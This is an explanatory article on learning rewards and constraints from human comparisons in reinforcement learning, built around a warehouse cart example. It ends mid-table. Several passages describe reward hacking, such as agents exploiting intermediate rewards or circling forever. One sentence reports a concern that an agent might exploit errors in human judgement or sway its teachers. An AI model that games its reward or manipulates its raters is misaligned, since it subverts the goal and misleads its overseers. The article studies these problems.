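# Learning rewards and constraints from human feedback in reinforcement learning

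## Rewards, constraints and why people are asked to compare behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, guided by a numerical score. Usually a programmer writes the formula for that score in advance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge what the system does, most often by picking the better of two recorded examples, and software infers from their judgements what the system should aim for. The software can also use these judgements to infer limits that the system has to stay within. Researchers have applied these methods to video games, simulated and physical robots, and the language models behind chat assistants.

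### The reinforcement learning loop

The learning system, called the agent, observes its surroundings and takes an action, then receives a new observation and a reward, a single number that grades the step it has just taken. This cycle repeats until the run ends. For example, a driverless cart that carries boxes across a warehouse observes through cameras and wheel sensors and acts by changing its speed and direction. Its reward might be 20 points on delivery, minus one point for every ten metres driven. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge as an example, where the observation is the image on the screen, the action is a choice from a fixed set of moves, and the reward is the game score.

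A policy maps an agent's observations to its actions. It may specify one action for each situation or give a probability to every available action. A trajectory is the full record of observations and actions in one run of the policy. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, and human judges often see only segments. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people clips of one to two seconds.

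The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory or segment. If the agent is in state $s_t$ at step $t$ and takes action $a_t$, and the run lasts $H$ steps, the return of the trajectory $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r$ is the reward function. Many papers also multiply each reward by a power of a discount factor between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. Suppose the cart has two routes to the loading bay. A dry detour of 100 metres has a return of 20 − 10 = 10 points, and a shortcut of 80 metres has a return of 20 − 8 = 12.

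The same policy can produce different trajectories, because other traffic interferes or because the policy is partly random. The agent's objective is therefore the expected return, the average of $R(\tau)$ over the trajectories that the policy produces. Some algorithms estimate the return that will follow each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy directly, and many combine the two. In all of them, only the reward function distinguishes good trajectories from bad ones.

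### Why rewards are hard to write by hand

The cart's shortcut crosses one wet stretch of floor. The formula above has no term for water, so an agent that maximises expected return will take the shortcut on every trip. A programmer can add a penalty for crossing water, but has to decide how large it should be. The programmer then has to do the same for braking sharply near people, blocking a doorway, and anything else that nobody mentioned because it seemed obvious.

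It is hard to write a reward for household tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, which are examples from Christiano and colleagues, because the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings and nobody knows what that function is. Even in a standard research task, the reward is a mixture that someone had to choose. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward for a simulated walker, used as a benchmark, as a combination of a reward for staying up, a reward for moving forward and a penalty for effort.

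An agent rewarded only for completing a long task may go through thousands of runs without receiving any reward to learn from. Designers respond by adding rewards for intermediate progress. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) warn that these added terms often reward behaviour that usually accompanies success but has no value of its own. This can lead to reward hacking, behaviour that scores well on the reward in use but badly by the intended goal. Their examples include agents that gathered intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points.

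In practice, engineers guess a reward, train an agent with it, look at the result and guess again. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that all eight research teams that explained how they arrived at their rewards had adjusted weights or terms by trial and error until the trained policy satisfied them. Eight teams in one field is a small sample, though the paper suggests that the practice may be widespread in other fields. Testing each guess takes a lot of time and computation because, as *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, it requires training an agent to completion.

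Trial and error also covers only the situations that somebody tried. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that designers check a reward against the training scenarios they think of, and that the same reward can produce unwanted behaviour in a new one, such as unfamiliar terrain. For example, a cart whose engineers tuned its reward on dry floors may behave badly on wet ones. They propose treating the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted rather than as a definition of it.

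### Why judging is often easier than demonstrating

An alternative is to show the agent what to do. In imitation learning, the agent copies recorded human actions. In inverse reinforcement learning, software searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour would be best, then trains an agent on that function.

Demonstrations do not identify a single reward function, because many reward functions explain the same behaviour. Even a useless one that gives every action the same score fits, since it makes any behaviour optimal. Kaufmann and colleagues add that agents trained on demonstrations struggle to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

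Often nobody can give a good demonstration. Christiano and colleagues mention robots with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Swarm robotics, in which many simple robots act together, is an even clearer case. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, observe that an expert can hardly impersonate one robot in a swarm and usually does not know what that robot ought to do. They compare the problem to designing the behaviour of an ant so that the colony achieves a given task. The expert can still watch two attempts and tell which came closer to achieving the task. Another practical advantage is that the robot can carry out every behaviour she sees, because it has just done so.

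Zhang and colleagues compare the person giving feedback to a sports coach, who usually cannot perform at the level of a professional athlete but can still help the athlete with feedback. The analogy holds only to the extent that the coach can see what matters. For example, a supervisor who cannot see the water in a clip has no reason to object to the shortcut. Kaufmann and colleagues report a continuing debate on this point, including the concern that an agent might learn to exploit errors in human judgement or influence its teachers to give feedback that is easier to satisfy.

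Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare two clips rather than score each one, because they found comparisons easier for people to provide in some domains and just as useful for learning what people preferred. Modern agents may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than people could judge by either method. The usual solution is to collect judgements on a small part of that experience and fit a function to them, called a learned reward, that can score the rest automatically.

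### Limits on behaviour

Some of the things people want from an agent are limits. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its battery runs out. The energy used at each step adds up, and the total must stay below what the battery holds.

To express this, researchers add a second function alongside the reward. A cost function $c(s_t, a_t)$ scores how far each step counts towards breaking the constraint, and the total cost of a trajectory, $C(\tau)$, is the sum of those scores. The threshold $\kappa$ is the largest total cost that the constraint allows. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$, the average of $R(\tau)$ over the trajectories it produces, and $J_C(\pi)$ for its expected total cost, the average of $C(\tau)$ over the same trajectories. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional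 Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the resulting problem as

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{such that} \quad J_C(\pi) \le \kappa$$

The goal is to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected return among all policies whose expected total cost is at or below the threshold. This setting is called a constrained Markov decision process. The same problem, with discounted sums, appears in recent work such as *SGPC* (2026).

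Suppose the cart incurs a cost of 1 each time it crosses the wet stretch and 0 otherwise. With a threshold of 0, the cart cannot cross, so its best option is the detour, which earns 10 points. With a threshold of 1, it can cross on every trip and earn 12. With a threshold of 0.25, the best policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.25 on each trip, for an expected return of 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 10 = 10.5 points. This policy satisfies the constraint on average, although the cart still crosses the wet stretch on about one trip in four.

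Whether a limit on average cost is enough depends on what happens when a single run goes wrong. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out seven common ways to write a constraint, several of them stricter than a limit on the average. One caps the probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state. Another requires the total cost to stay within the threshold in every run (strictly, with probability one). For the cart with a threshold of 0.25, this rules out the shortcut entirely, since one crossing has a cost of 1. Others apply at every step, with a threshold that may change over time, as a speed limit changes along a road. Wachi and colleagues say the average version is popular because it is mathematically convenient. Expected cost has the same form as expected return, so methods built for one can be used for the other.

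None of these formulations supplies the cost function. An engineer can write one for a battery, but many other limits have no accurate formula, so software has to learn a function that separates acceptable steps from unacceptable ones. Learning this function is a second use for human judgements. People can also state limits in formal logic or ordinary English. Wachi and colleagues mention both, and they regard English as promising because the general public can read it.

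### History

Before 2011, people were already steering learning agents by giving out rewards themselves or advising on individual actions. Work on inferring an objective from comparisons began that year, when two groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. In Akrour and colleagues' system, a robot demonstrated a policy and an expert ranked it against earlier ones. Software then fitted an estimate of the return to those rankings, and the robot used the estimate to find its next candidate. They aimed to use no more than a couple of hundred rankings, and tested the method on a robot looking for a target in a maze and on two robots that had to synchronise their movements. In *Preference-Based Policy Iteration*, Cheng, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2011) wanted to free reinforcement learning from its dependence on numerical rewards. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag,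 2012) added active learning, in which software chooses what to show the expert next. These early systems handled small problems. According to Christiano and colleagues, the work of Akrour's group covered continuous tasks with four degrees of freedom and small discrete ones, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features.

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind applied the idea to deep neural networks, testing it on Atari games and simulated robots. People compared short clips instead of whole trajectories, which let the team gather about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier experiments for less than ten times the human effort. Developers of language models then adopted the method, asking people to compare pieces of text, and the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" dates from that period. Later work added constraints. Wachi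 and colleagues single out Safe RLHF, a 2023 method meant to keep a model's answers harmless while preserving their usefulness.

*OHP-RL* (2026) and *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) use human preferences to train robots to handle objects. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) is a benchmark for robots that adapt to the preferences of individual users. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) cites, among other studies, one on assistive robots for people with paralysis and one on the gait of two-legged robots.

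### The cart and its supervisors

Suppose the warehouse managers distrust their formula and ask the shift supervisors to compare trips instead. A supervisor watches two clips side by side, one of the cart taking the dry detour and one of it taking the shortcut across the wet stretch, and says which trip was better. She doesn't see the 10 points or the 12. Over several weeks, the supervisors compare many such pairs and mostly choose the detour.

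The engineers can use these answers to fit a new reward that scores the detour higher than the shortcut. They can instead keep the original points and learn a constraint, which consists of a cost function that measures driving on the wet stretch and a threshold that the total cost may not exceed. Or they can look for a written rule, such as "do not drive on wet floor when a dry route is open", which a supervisor can read and correct. A preference for the detour over the shortcut is consistent with all three, so it doesn't show by itself whether driving on the wet floor should lower the score or be forbidden.

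## Collecting comparisons and labels

Before fitting a reward or a constraint to the supervisors' answers, the engineers have to decide what to ask, which trips to show and how much of each trip to include. Depending on these choices, an hour of a supervisor's time can produce hundreds of useful answers or only a handful.

### What to ask for

The usual question is which of two clips is better. The table compares it with the alternatives.

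| Question or answer | What the learning software gets | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two clips is better? | The order of the two clips, without the size of the gap or whether either is acceptable | Two clips to watch |
| "Equal" | Evidence that both clips deserve about the same score | Two clips to watch |
| "Cannot compare" | No information about the score | Two clips to watch |
| Score this clip out of ten | A position on a scale, and so the size of the gaps | One clip to watch, and the effort of keeping the scale steady |
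| Which of two groups of trips is better? | Which of two styles of behaviour the person prefers | Four or more trips to watch |
| Is this clip safe or unsafe? | The side of a limit on which the clip falls | One clip to watch |

Christiano and colleagues also let people answer that two clips were equal or that they could not compare them. They recorded "equal" as half a vote for each clip and threw away the pairs that people could not compare. Ties are common in games where points are rare, because both clips may contain no points. The team found that ties still helped the reward model if there were not too many.

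Christiano and colleagues found that people gave comparisons more consistently than scores, especially on simulated robot tasks, although scores should carry more information. They also tested perfect scores by having software report each clip's true return. Even then, a reward fitted to comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks than one fitted to scores, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that the scores were hard to predict. On Atari games, where the team had reduced each reward to roughly its sign, neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

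Labeling the shortcut safe or unsafe shows whether supervisors who prefer the detour would still accept the shortcut, so such labels can help set a threshold. Zhang and colleagues note that forms of human guidance involve a trade-off between the information they provide and the effort they require. For safety labels, this trade-off depends heavily on which clips people see. If half the clips are unsafe, each label provides one bit of information, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer. If only 2% are unsafe, the average falls to 0.14 bits, because the supervisor almost always answers "safe", as expected.

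*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) tested group comparison on a simulated robot that searches houses for objects. The robot used one policy, already trained to accept different weights on five objectives: saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, inspecting objects and staying safe. The software therefore only had to infer five weights for each user. Each group of trajectories came from a different region of possible weights, and when the user chose a group, the software ruled out the region that the losing group came from.

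The team kept the amount of viewing equal at 100 trajectories, which made 50 pairs, 25 comparisons between groups of two, or ten comparisons between groups of five. They inferred weights for five scenarios, such as a search at midnight while a child sleeps, and showed participants a trajectory made for the scenario beside one made for a different scenario. Participants preferred the matching trajectory 55.2% of the time when the weights came from pairs, 65.0% when they came from groups of two, and 58.8% when they came from groups of five. The paper's claim that group comparison is 17.8% more effective refers to the relative increase from 55.2% to 65.0%, which is a gain of 9.8 percentage points.

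Guessing would score 50%, so 50 pairwise answers had taught the software very little. A single written instruction, which ChatGPT converted into weights, scored 60.0%. The software ruled out regions of weights only in the group condition, so the group and pairwise conditions differed in more than the grouping. The similarity between the inferred weights and weights chosen by experts was 0.935 after 25 group answers and 0.358 after 50 pairwise answers. It took 500 pairwise answers to reach 0.897. These results support group comparison where engineers already know which terms belong in the reward and need only the weights. With equal viewing, the method reduces the number of answers but not the watching time. It has no obvious counterpart when the software must also learn the terms.

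### How long a clip to show

Christiano and colleagues used clips of 1.5 seconds for the simulated robots and 1.7 seconds for Atari. Their contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. Longer clips were each more useful than shorter ones, but less useful per frame. With very short clips, people took a while to work out what was happening. Beyond a certain length, response time grew roughly linearly with clip length, and the team tried to choose the shortest clip length for which this was true. On the robot tasks, single frames did much worse than clips for the same number of labels.

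The right clip length depends on the task. On the game Qbert, the agent never learned to beat the first level from human answers, and the team suspected that short clips of that game were confusing. A warehouse cart moving at one metre per second covers only a metre and a half in a 1.5-second clip, so a supervisor couldn't see where the cart had come from or whether it skidded afterwards. A six-second clip would be long enough to show the cart crossing a wet stretch six metres long.

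### Which clips to show

The engineers could pick clips at random from recent trips. If the cart takes the shortcut on half its trips, a random six-second clip has about an 8% chance of showing any water, and only about 15% of random pairs have one clip with water and one without.

Query selection means using software to choose more informative pairs. Christiano and colleagues used an ensemble, a set of reward models that they fitted to different random resamples of the answers collected so far. Their procedure had four steps:

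1. Draw ten times as many pairs of clips as people will see.
2. Use each of three reward models to predict the probability that a person would prefer the first clip.
3. Calculate the variance of the three predictions for each pair.
4. Show people the tenth of the pairs with the highest variance.

Suppose the three models give probabilities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 for one pair of cart clips. The variance is 0.082, so this pair is a strong candidate. For a second pair they give 0.48, 0.50 and 0.52. All three predictions are uncertain, but the variance is only 0.0003, so the pair goes to the bottom of the list. The procedure selects pairs on which the models disagree, on the theory that an answer will show some of them to be wrong.

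Choosing the pairs on which the reward models disagreed most did worse on some tasks than choosing pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues call this method a crude approximation to choosing pairs by the expected value of the information in each answer. It may have failed because three models give only a rough estimate of variance, or because the procedure scores each pair separately, so a batch can contain many near-copies of the same question. The models may also disagree most about odd behaviour that the agent will soon abandon, in which case the answers improve the reward where it no longer matters.

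The ensemble may also be at fault. In *PB²*, Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025) found that reward models in a neural-network ensemble quickly become alike. They trained several agents together, each with its own reward model from an ensemble, and this performed about as well as QPA, which they regarded as the best existing method. QPA trains one agent, picks pairs at random from that agent's current behaviour, and does not model uncertainty about the reward.

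### Producing better clips to choose from

Query selection can only choose among existing clips. If the cart always takes the shortcut, there is no clip of the detour to select. Two recent methods change the agent's behaviour while people are giving feedback, so that it produces more clips worth asking about.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, have the agent plan ahead with a learned model of how its surroundings respond. The planner imagines many sequences of actions and looks for the one with the highest value of

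$$\sum_{t=0}^{h-1}\gamma^t\left(\hat r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right)+\gamma^h\left(\hat q_h+\lambda_q\sigma^q_h\right)$$

Here $h$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward at step $t$, and $\hat q_h$ is the predicted return from step $h$ onwards. The three $\sigma$ terms measure uncertainty about the reward, how the environment responds, and the later return, and the $\lambda$ terms weight them. The agent therefore seeks behaviour that has a high predicted return or that its models cannot yet predict well. Once the labels run out, it stops planning this way and follows its learned policy.

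The team also changed how the software ranks pairs. It adds the average of the models' probabilities for the first clip to their standard deviation, then picks the pairs with the highest totals from across the agent's recorded experience. This can rank a pair on which the models agree above one on which they disagree. For example, a pair with predictions of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97 gets 0.97, while the pair above with predictions of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 gets 0.85. As the published algorithm is written, swapping the two clips also changes the total.

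On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, UBP2 averaged a 76.1% success rate over the course of training, compared with 62.6% for the same system without the uncertainty terms or the new ranking. Two earlier methods averaged 61.6% and 60.8%. Removing only the new ranking lowered UBP2's average to 69.3%. Removing only the reward uncertainty from the planning lowered UBP2's average by just 0.6 points, so this uncertainty seems to have contributed little to the planning. Software generated all the labels from the true reward, with a limit of 500 to 10,000 labels depending on the task. On the hardest task, hammering a nail, UBP2 used all 10,000 labels and averaged 29.9%.

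Driss and colleagues instead train three policies at once. One policy maximises only the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for reaching states that a classifier can recognise as theirs, but only while their return is at least 90% of the first policy's. People then compare clips from the three policies. For the cart, one policy might take the shortcut and another the detour, provided the current reward rates the two routes almost equally.

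This helped most when the simulated judges made mistakes. When the judges always picked the clip with the higher true return, PB² and QPA performed about equally well on simulated walking and running tasks. Driss and colleagues also tested judges that answered at random whenever two returns were within 10% of each other. With these judges, PB² reached a return of about 750 on one walking task, against about 400 for QPA. The results with very few labels were less consistent. In a simple navigation task, PB² was ahead of QPA after four comparisons (−211 against −406) but slightly behind after ten. In a maze, it had the lowest average return of the five methods after eight comparisons and the highest after 20. Each of these averages comes from five runs that varied widely.

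The advantage with judges who make mistakes depends on the assumption that people misjudge clips when their returns are close. Real judges may also struggle to compare clips that look very different, such as a slow, careful trip and a fast one that cuts a corner. Neither study used human judges, so the claim that more varied clips are easier to compare still needs to be tested with people.

### When to ask

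An agent in training keeps changing, and answers about its early behaviour soon go out of date. Yet it needs a usable reward from the start. Christiano and colleagues dealt with this by asking often at first and then less and less. On the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy. After that, the rate of questions after $T$ steps was proportional to

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T+2{,}000{,}000}$$

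so it had halved by step two million and fallen to a quarter by step six million. On Atari, the first 500 of 5,500 comparisons came from an untrained policy.

The team also tried collecting every comparison before training began. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never scored, so the same rally went on indefinitely.

People do not answer at a steady rate, which can affect the result. On one of the robot tasks, progress was uneven because a contractor departed from the schedule. On Atari, human answers often trained the agent only about as well as 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reasons may include mistakes, disagreements between contractors, and uneven labelling, which can concentrate the answers on a narrow part of the game. A warehouse would face the same problem if supervisors answered only during quiet hours,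 when the cart meets little traffic.

### What to tell the people who judge

Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a guide for each task. The general instruction was to choose the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what the clip showed. For Atari, contractors first had to play the game for five minutes. They were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so they were not to favor an agent for having more lives left. This instruction matters because the two clips in a pair usually begin in different situations.

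The guides also ranked the criteria. For a simulated one-legged hopper, moving to the right mattered most, and height broke ties. For a robot arm reaching for a target, staying at a middling distance throughout the clip ranked above being close for part of it and far away for the rest. Contractors could answer "tie" when the clips looked about the same, or "can't tell" when they could not follow what was happening. The Atari instructions were to use "can't tell" sparingly.

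People cannot judge what a clip does not show, even if the guide asks them to. The benchmark's rewards penalised large forces in the robots' joints, and the team removed those penalties because a person cannot see such forces.

Detailed instructions shape the reward that the software learns. On a four-legged robot, human answers produced better results than perfect simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. That preference was useful, but it came from the researchers. Similarly, if the cart's engineers tell supervisors to prefer dry floors, the answers will mostly repeat the engineers' opinion. Asking supervisors which trip they would rather see again lets them use their own judgement, although their answers may vary more.

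### A labelling budget for the cart

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost $36 at the US minimum wage. Computing for one Atari run cost about $25. They also trained a simulated robot to perform backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

Suppose the warehouse also plans 900 comparisons, divided among four supervisors. Its clips last six seconds, about four times as long as those in the 2017 study, so if answer time increases in proportion to clip length, each answer would take 12 to 20 seconds. The budget below assumes 16 seconds for a comparison and eight for a safety label on a single clip. It also includes 90 repeated comparisons to check whether supervisors agree with one another.

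| Task | Number | Seconds each | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the guide and practising | 4 supervisors | 900 | 1.0 |
| Comparisons before training | 225 | 16 | 1.0 |
| Comparisons during training | 675 | 16 | 3.0 |
| Repeated comparisons | 90 | 16 | 0.4 |
| Safe or unsafe labels | 450 | 8 | 1.0 |
| Total | 1,440 answers | | 6.4 |

Each supervisor would spend about an hour and 36 minutes on the work, spread over the training period. The total would be 5.3 hours if each comparison took 12 seconds, and 7.5 hours if each took 20. If supervisors answer "cannot compare" one time in ten, 810 of the 900 comparisons will be usable. At 16 seconds each, the 10,000 labels that Nabail and colleagues used for the hammering task would take 44 hours. Such robot-arm tasks commonly use 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons, and Driss and colleagues consider even that many unrealistic for human judges.

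The choice of clips matters more to this budget than a few seconds per answer. With random pairs, only about 134 of the 900 comparisons would be between a clip with water and a clip without it. The rest would take 3.4 hours and provide almost no information about wet floors. If the engineers reserve 300 of the 900 pairs for comparing clips of the wet stretch with clips of the detour, about 390 comparisons would be between a clip with water and one without, and the supervisors would spend no extra time.

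## Fitting a reward function to comparisons

Supervisors choose between two options at a time, but an agent in training needs a reward for every step. Engineers start with a formula that uses a candidate reward function to predict which option a person will choose. Software then searches for the reward function whose predictions best match the supervisors' choices. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other.

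### The standard fit

The learned reward $\hat r$ is usually a neural network that takes an observation and an action and outputs a number. For each pair of segments, the software adds up these numbers over the steps of each segment, which gives two predicted returns, $\hat R(\sigma^1)$ and $\hat R(\sigma^2)$. It then passes the difference through the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability:

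$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\left(\hat R(\sigma^1)-\hat R(\sigma^2)\right)}}$$

This is the predicted chance that a person prefers the first segment. The sum does not discount later rewards, so it assumes that people don't care when in the clip something happens. To measure how far the prediction is from the person's answer, the software uses the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}=-\mu\ln\hat P-(1-\mu)\ln(1-\hat P)$$

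Here $\mu$ is 1 if the person preferred the first segment, 0 if she preferred the second, and ½ if she called them equal. The software adjusts $\hat r$ to minimize the total loss over all answers.

For example, if the predicted returns are 3 and 1, the difference is 2 and the predicted probability that the person prefers the first segment is 0.881. If she does, the loss is −ln 0.881 = 0.127. If she prefers the second, it is −ln 0.119 = 2.127. An answer of "equal" has a loss of 1.127, which would fall to 0.693 if the predicted returns were equal.

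The slope of the loss with respect to the gap in return is $\hat P-\mu$. In this example, the slope has size 0.119 when an answer agrees with the prediction, and training widens the gap. When an answer disagrees, the slope has size 0.881 and training narrows the gap. If many people judge the same pair, the slopes average to zero when the predicted probability equals the share of people who chose the first segment.

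### A penalty for the wet floor

Suppose the supervisors compare 100 pairs of whole trips, each with one trip by the dry detour and one by the shortcut, and choose the detour 88 times. The engineers keep the existing points for deliveries and distance and fit only a penalty $w$ for crossing the wet stretch. The detour's return is still 10, and the shortcut's is now 12 − $w$.

The predicted probability equals 0.88 when the gap in return is ln(88/12) ≈ 2. Solving 10 − (12 − $w$) = 2 gives a penalty of about 4, which lowers the return of the shortcut to 8. With only 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the penalty runs from about 3.4 to 4.6. An agent that maximises expected return will take the detour every time, although the supervisors chose the shortcut in 12 of the 100 comparisons. The fit assumes that enough reward can outweigh the penalty, but the same answers could come from a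 rule that supervisors sometimes overlooked.

The penalty of 4 also depends on the scale of the existing points. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people choose the better option 73% of the time when the gap is one point, but nobody set the points for delivery and distance with this in mind. If the supervisors were half as sensitive to points as the formula assumes, the gap would have to be 4 instead of 2, and the penalty 6. The engineers can check the scale by asking supervisors to compare dry trips that differ by ten metres, which is worth one point. If the scale is right, supervisors should choose the shorter trip about 73% of the time.

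If all 100 answers favour the dry trip, the average loss keeps falling as the penalty grows, from 0.127 at a penalty of 4 to 0.002 at a penalty of 8. No finite penalty is best, so the software keeps increasing it. Engineers prevent this with regularisation, which adds a term to the loss that is larger for extreme values. The table shows the fitted penalty when $\lambda w^2$ is added to the average loss.

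| Strength of regularisation, $\lambda$ | Penalty if 88 of 100 favour the dry trip | Penalty if all 100 do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.5 | 4.4 |
| 0.001 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 8.4 |
| 0 | 4.0 | No limit |

When the supervisors disagree, their answers largely determine the penalty. When they are unanimous, their answers show only that the penalty is well above 2, and the engineers' choice of $\lambda$ determines its size. A penalty of 8.4 fitted to unanimous answers is therefore no evidence that the supervisors object to water twice as much as a penalty of 4 would suggest.

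### Ensembles, held-out answers and random mistakes

A neural network can have the same problem on a larger scale. It usually has far more parameters than there are answers, so it can match every answer by assigning extreme rewards to irrelevant details of the clips. Christiano and colleagues added several safeguards to the basic fit.

For each of the three reward models in the ensemble used for query selection, they held out 1/e (about 37%) of the answers as a test. They adjusted the regularisation to keep the loss on those answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. A ratio close to 1 is a sign that the regularisation is stopping the model from learning all it could, and a much higher ratio is a sign that the model has memorised its training answers. With the cart's 810 usable comparisons, each model would have about 298 held-out answers.

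The learned reward was the average of the three models. The team normalised each model separately before averaging, because models can represent the same preferences on different scales. For example, one model might give dry driving 0 and wet driving −4, while another gives them 50 and 42. The raw average would mostly reflect the second model, but their values match exactly once both are shifted to a mean of 0 and scaled to the same spread. The team also normalised the rewards before training the agent on them. This discards the original scale, which is harmless when the learned reward is the only reward. The cart's engineers need to keep the scale because they add their learned penalty to existing points.

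Finally, the team assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. The predicted probability becomes 0.9 times the logistic value plus 0.05, so it never goes below 5% or above 95%. In the basic formula, a single wrong answer about a pair with a gap of 10 has a loss of 10, enough to distort the fit. With the adjustment, the loss is at most 3. For the cart, the adjustment raises the fitted penalty from 4 to about 4.5, because random answering now accounts for some of the 12 answers for the shortcut. If 95 or more of the 100 answers favoured the dry trip, random answering would account for all the others and the penalty would again have no limit.

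### What comparisons leave undetermined

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the standard fit is a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. A comparison therefore provides information about a feature's weight only if the options differ in that feature. Every trip the supervisors watched ended in a delivery, so we cannot estimate the reward for a delivery from their answers.

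The same problem affects the penalty. Each pair consisted of a dry trip of 100 metres and a wet one of 80, so distance and water always changed together. If the charge for distance is $d$ points per metre, the answers determine only that $w-20d$ is about 2. A penalty of 4 with the existing charge of 0.1 fits exactly as well as a penalty of 2 with no charge for distance, or a penalty of 6 with a charge of 0.2. The engineers got a single estimate because they held the distance charge fixed. To estimate both, they would need comparisons between dry trips of different lengths.

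Comparisons between segments of equal length also cannot reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, because it raises both returns by the same amount. The constant doesn't change which policy is best if every run lasts the same number of steps, but it can reverse the agent's goal if runs can end early. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a grid world where the agent loses one point per step until it reaches its destination. Adding two points per step makes the agent gain one point per step instead, so the best policy is to avoid the destination forever.

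Suppose the cart makes one decision per metre and the learned reward is 0.2 too high at every step. Each metre then earns 0.1 points instead of losing 0.1. The cart can collect 4 points for each 40-metre lap of the warehouse, so circling forever earns more than delivering its boxes. Comparing six-second clips would not reveal the error, because every clip has six steps and the error raises all their totals equally. Comparing whole trips could reveal it, because the detour takes 20 more steps than the shortcut.

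Christiano and colleagues avoided early endings. On the robot tasks, a robot that fell over received a penalty and carried on, and on Atari the agent got no signal when a life or a game ended. They said they did this because an ending gives away information about the task. Knox and colleagues suspect that the problem with constants, which caused very poor results in their own experiments, is partly why researchers commonly give every run the same length.

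Perfectly consistent answers may not be enough to determine how large the differences in reward are. In another of Knox and colleagues' examples, an agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a risk with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11, because its expected return is 0.5, but not if the prize is 9, which makes the expected return −0.5. In both cases, people who always choose the clip with the higher return will rank winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, so we can't tell from their answers whether the agent should take the risk. If people make more mistakes when returns are close, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, we can use their error rate to estimate the size of the differences. The cart's supervisors made no such mistakes, so their unanimous answers didn't determine the size of the penalty.

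### Partial return and regret

The fit described so far assumes that people compare the sum of the rewards within each segment. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return and argue that people also consider where a segment starts and how promising the situation is when it ends. They propose that people instead judge how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best available decisions.

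Write $V^*(s)$ for the highest expected return that any policy can achieve from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^*(s,a)$ for the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and makes the best possible decisions afterwards. The regret of a segment is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=\sum_t\left[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

It is zero if the agent took the best available action at every step, and positive otherwise. The predicted chance that a person prefers the first segment is the logistic function of the second segment's regret minus the first's. Where chance plays no part in what happens, the sum simplifies to

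$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\left[R(\sigma)+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

so the partial return $R(\sigma)$ is one of its three components.

In the grid world where each step has a reward of −1, one clip might show two steps towards the destination and another two steps away from it. Both have a partial return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that people will choose at random. The clip that moves towards the destination has a regret of 0. The other has a regret of 4, because the agent has lost two points and will lose two more getting back to where it started. The regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first clip. Knox and colleagues also imagine one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall and another of a car that escapes a crash by scraping the wall. The clip of the speeding car has the higher partial return because it ends just before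 the crash.

The two models also make different predictions about the cart, even with the same penalty of 4. In the table, the aisles are too narrow for the cart to turn round, and each short clip lasts six seconds.

| Pair | Share preferring the first, by partial return | Share preferring the first, by regret |
|---|---|---|
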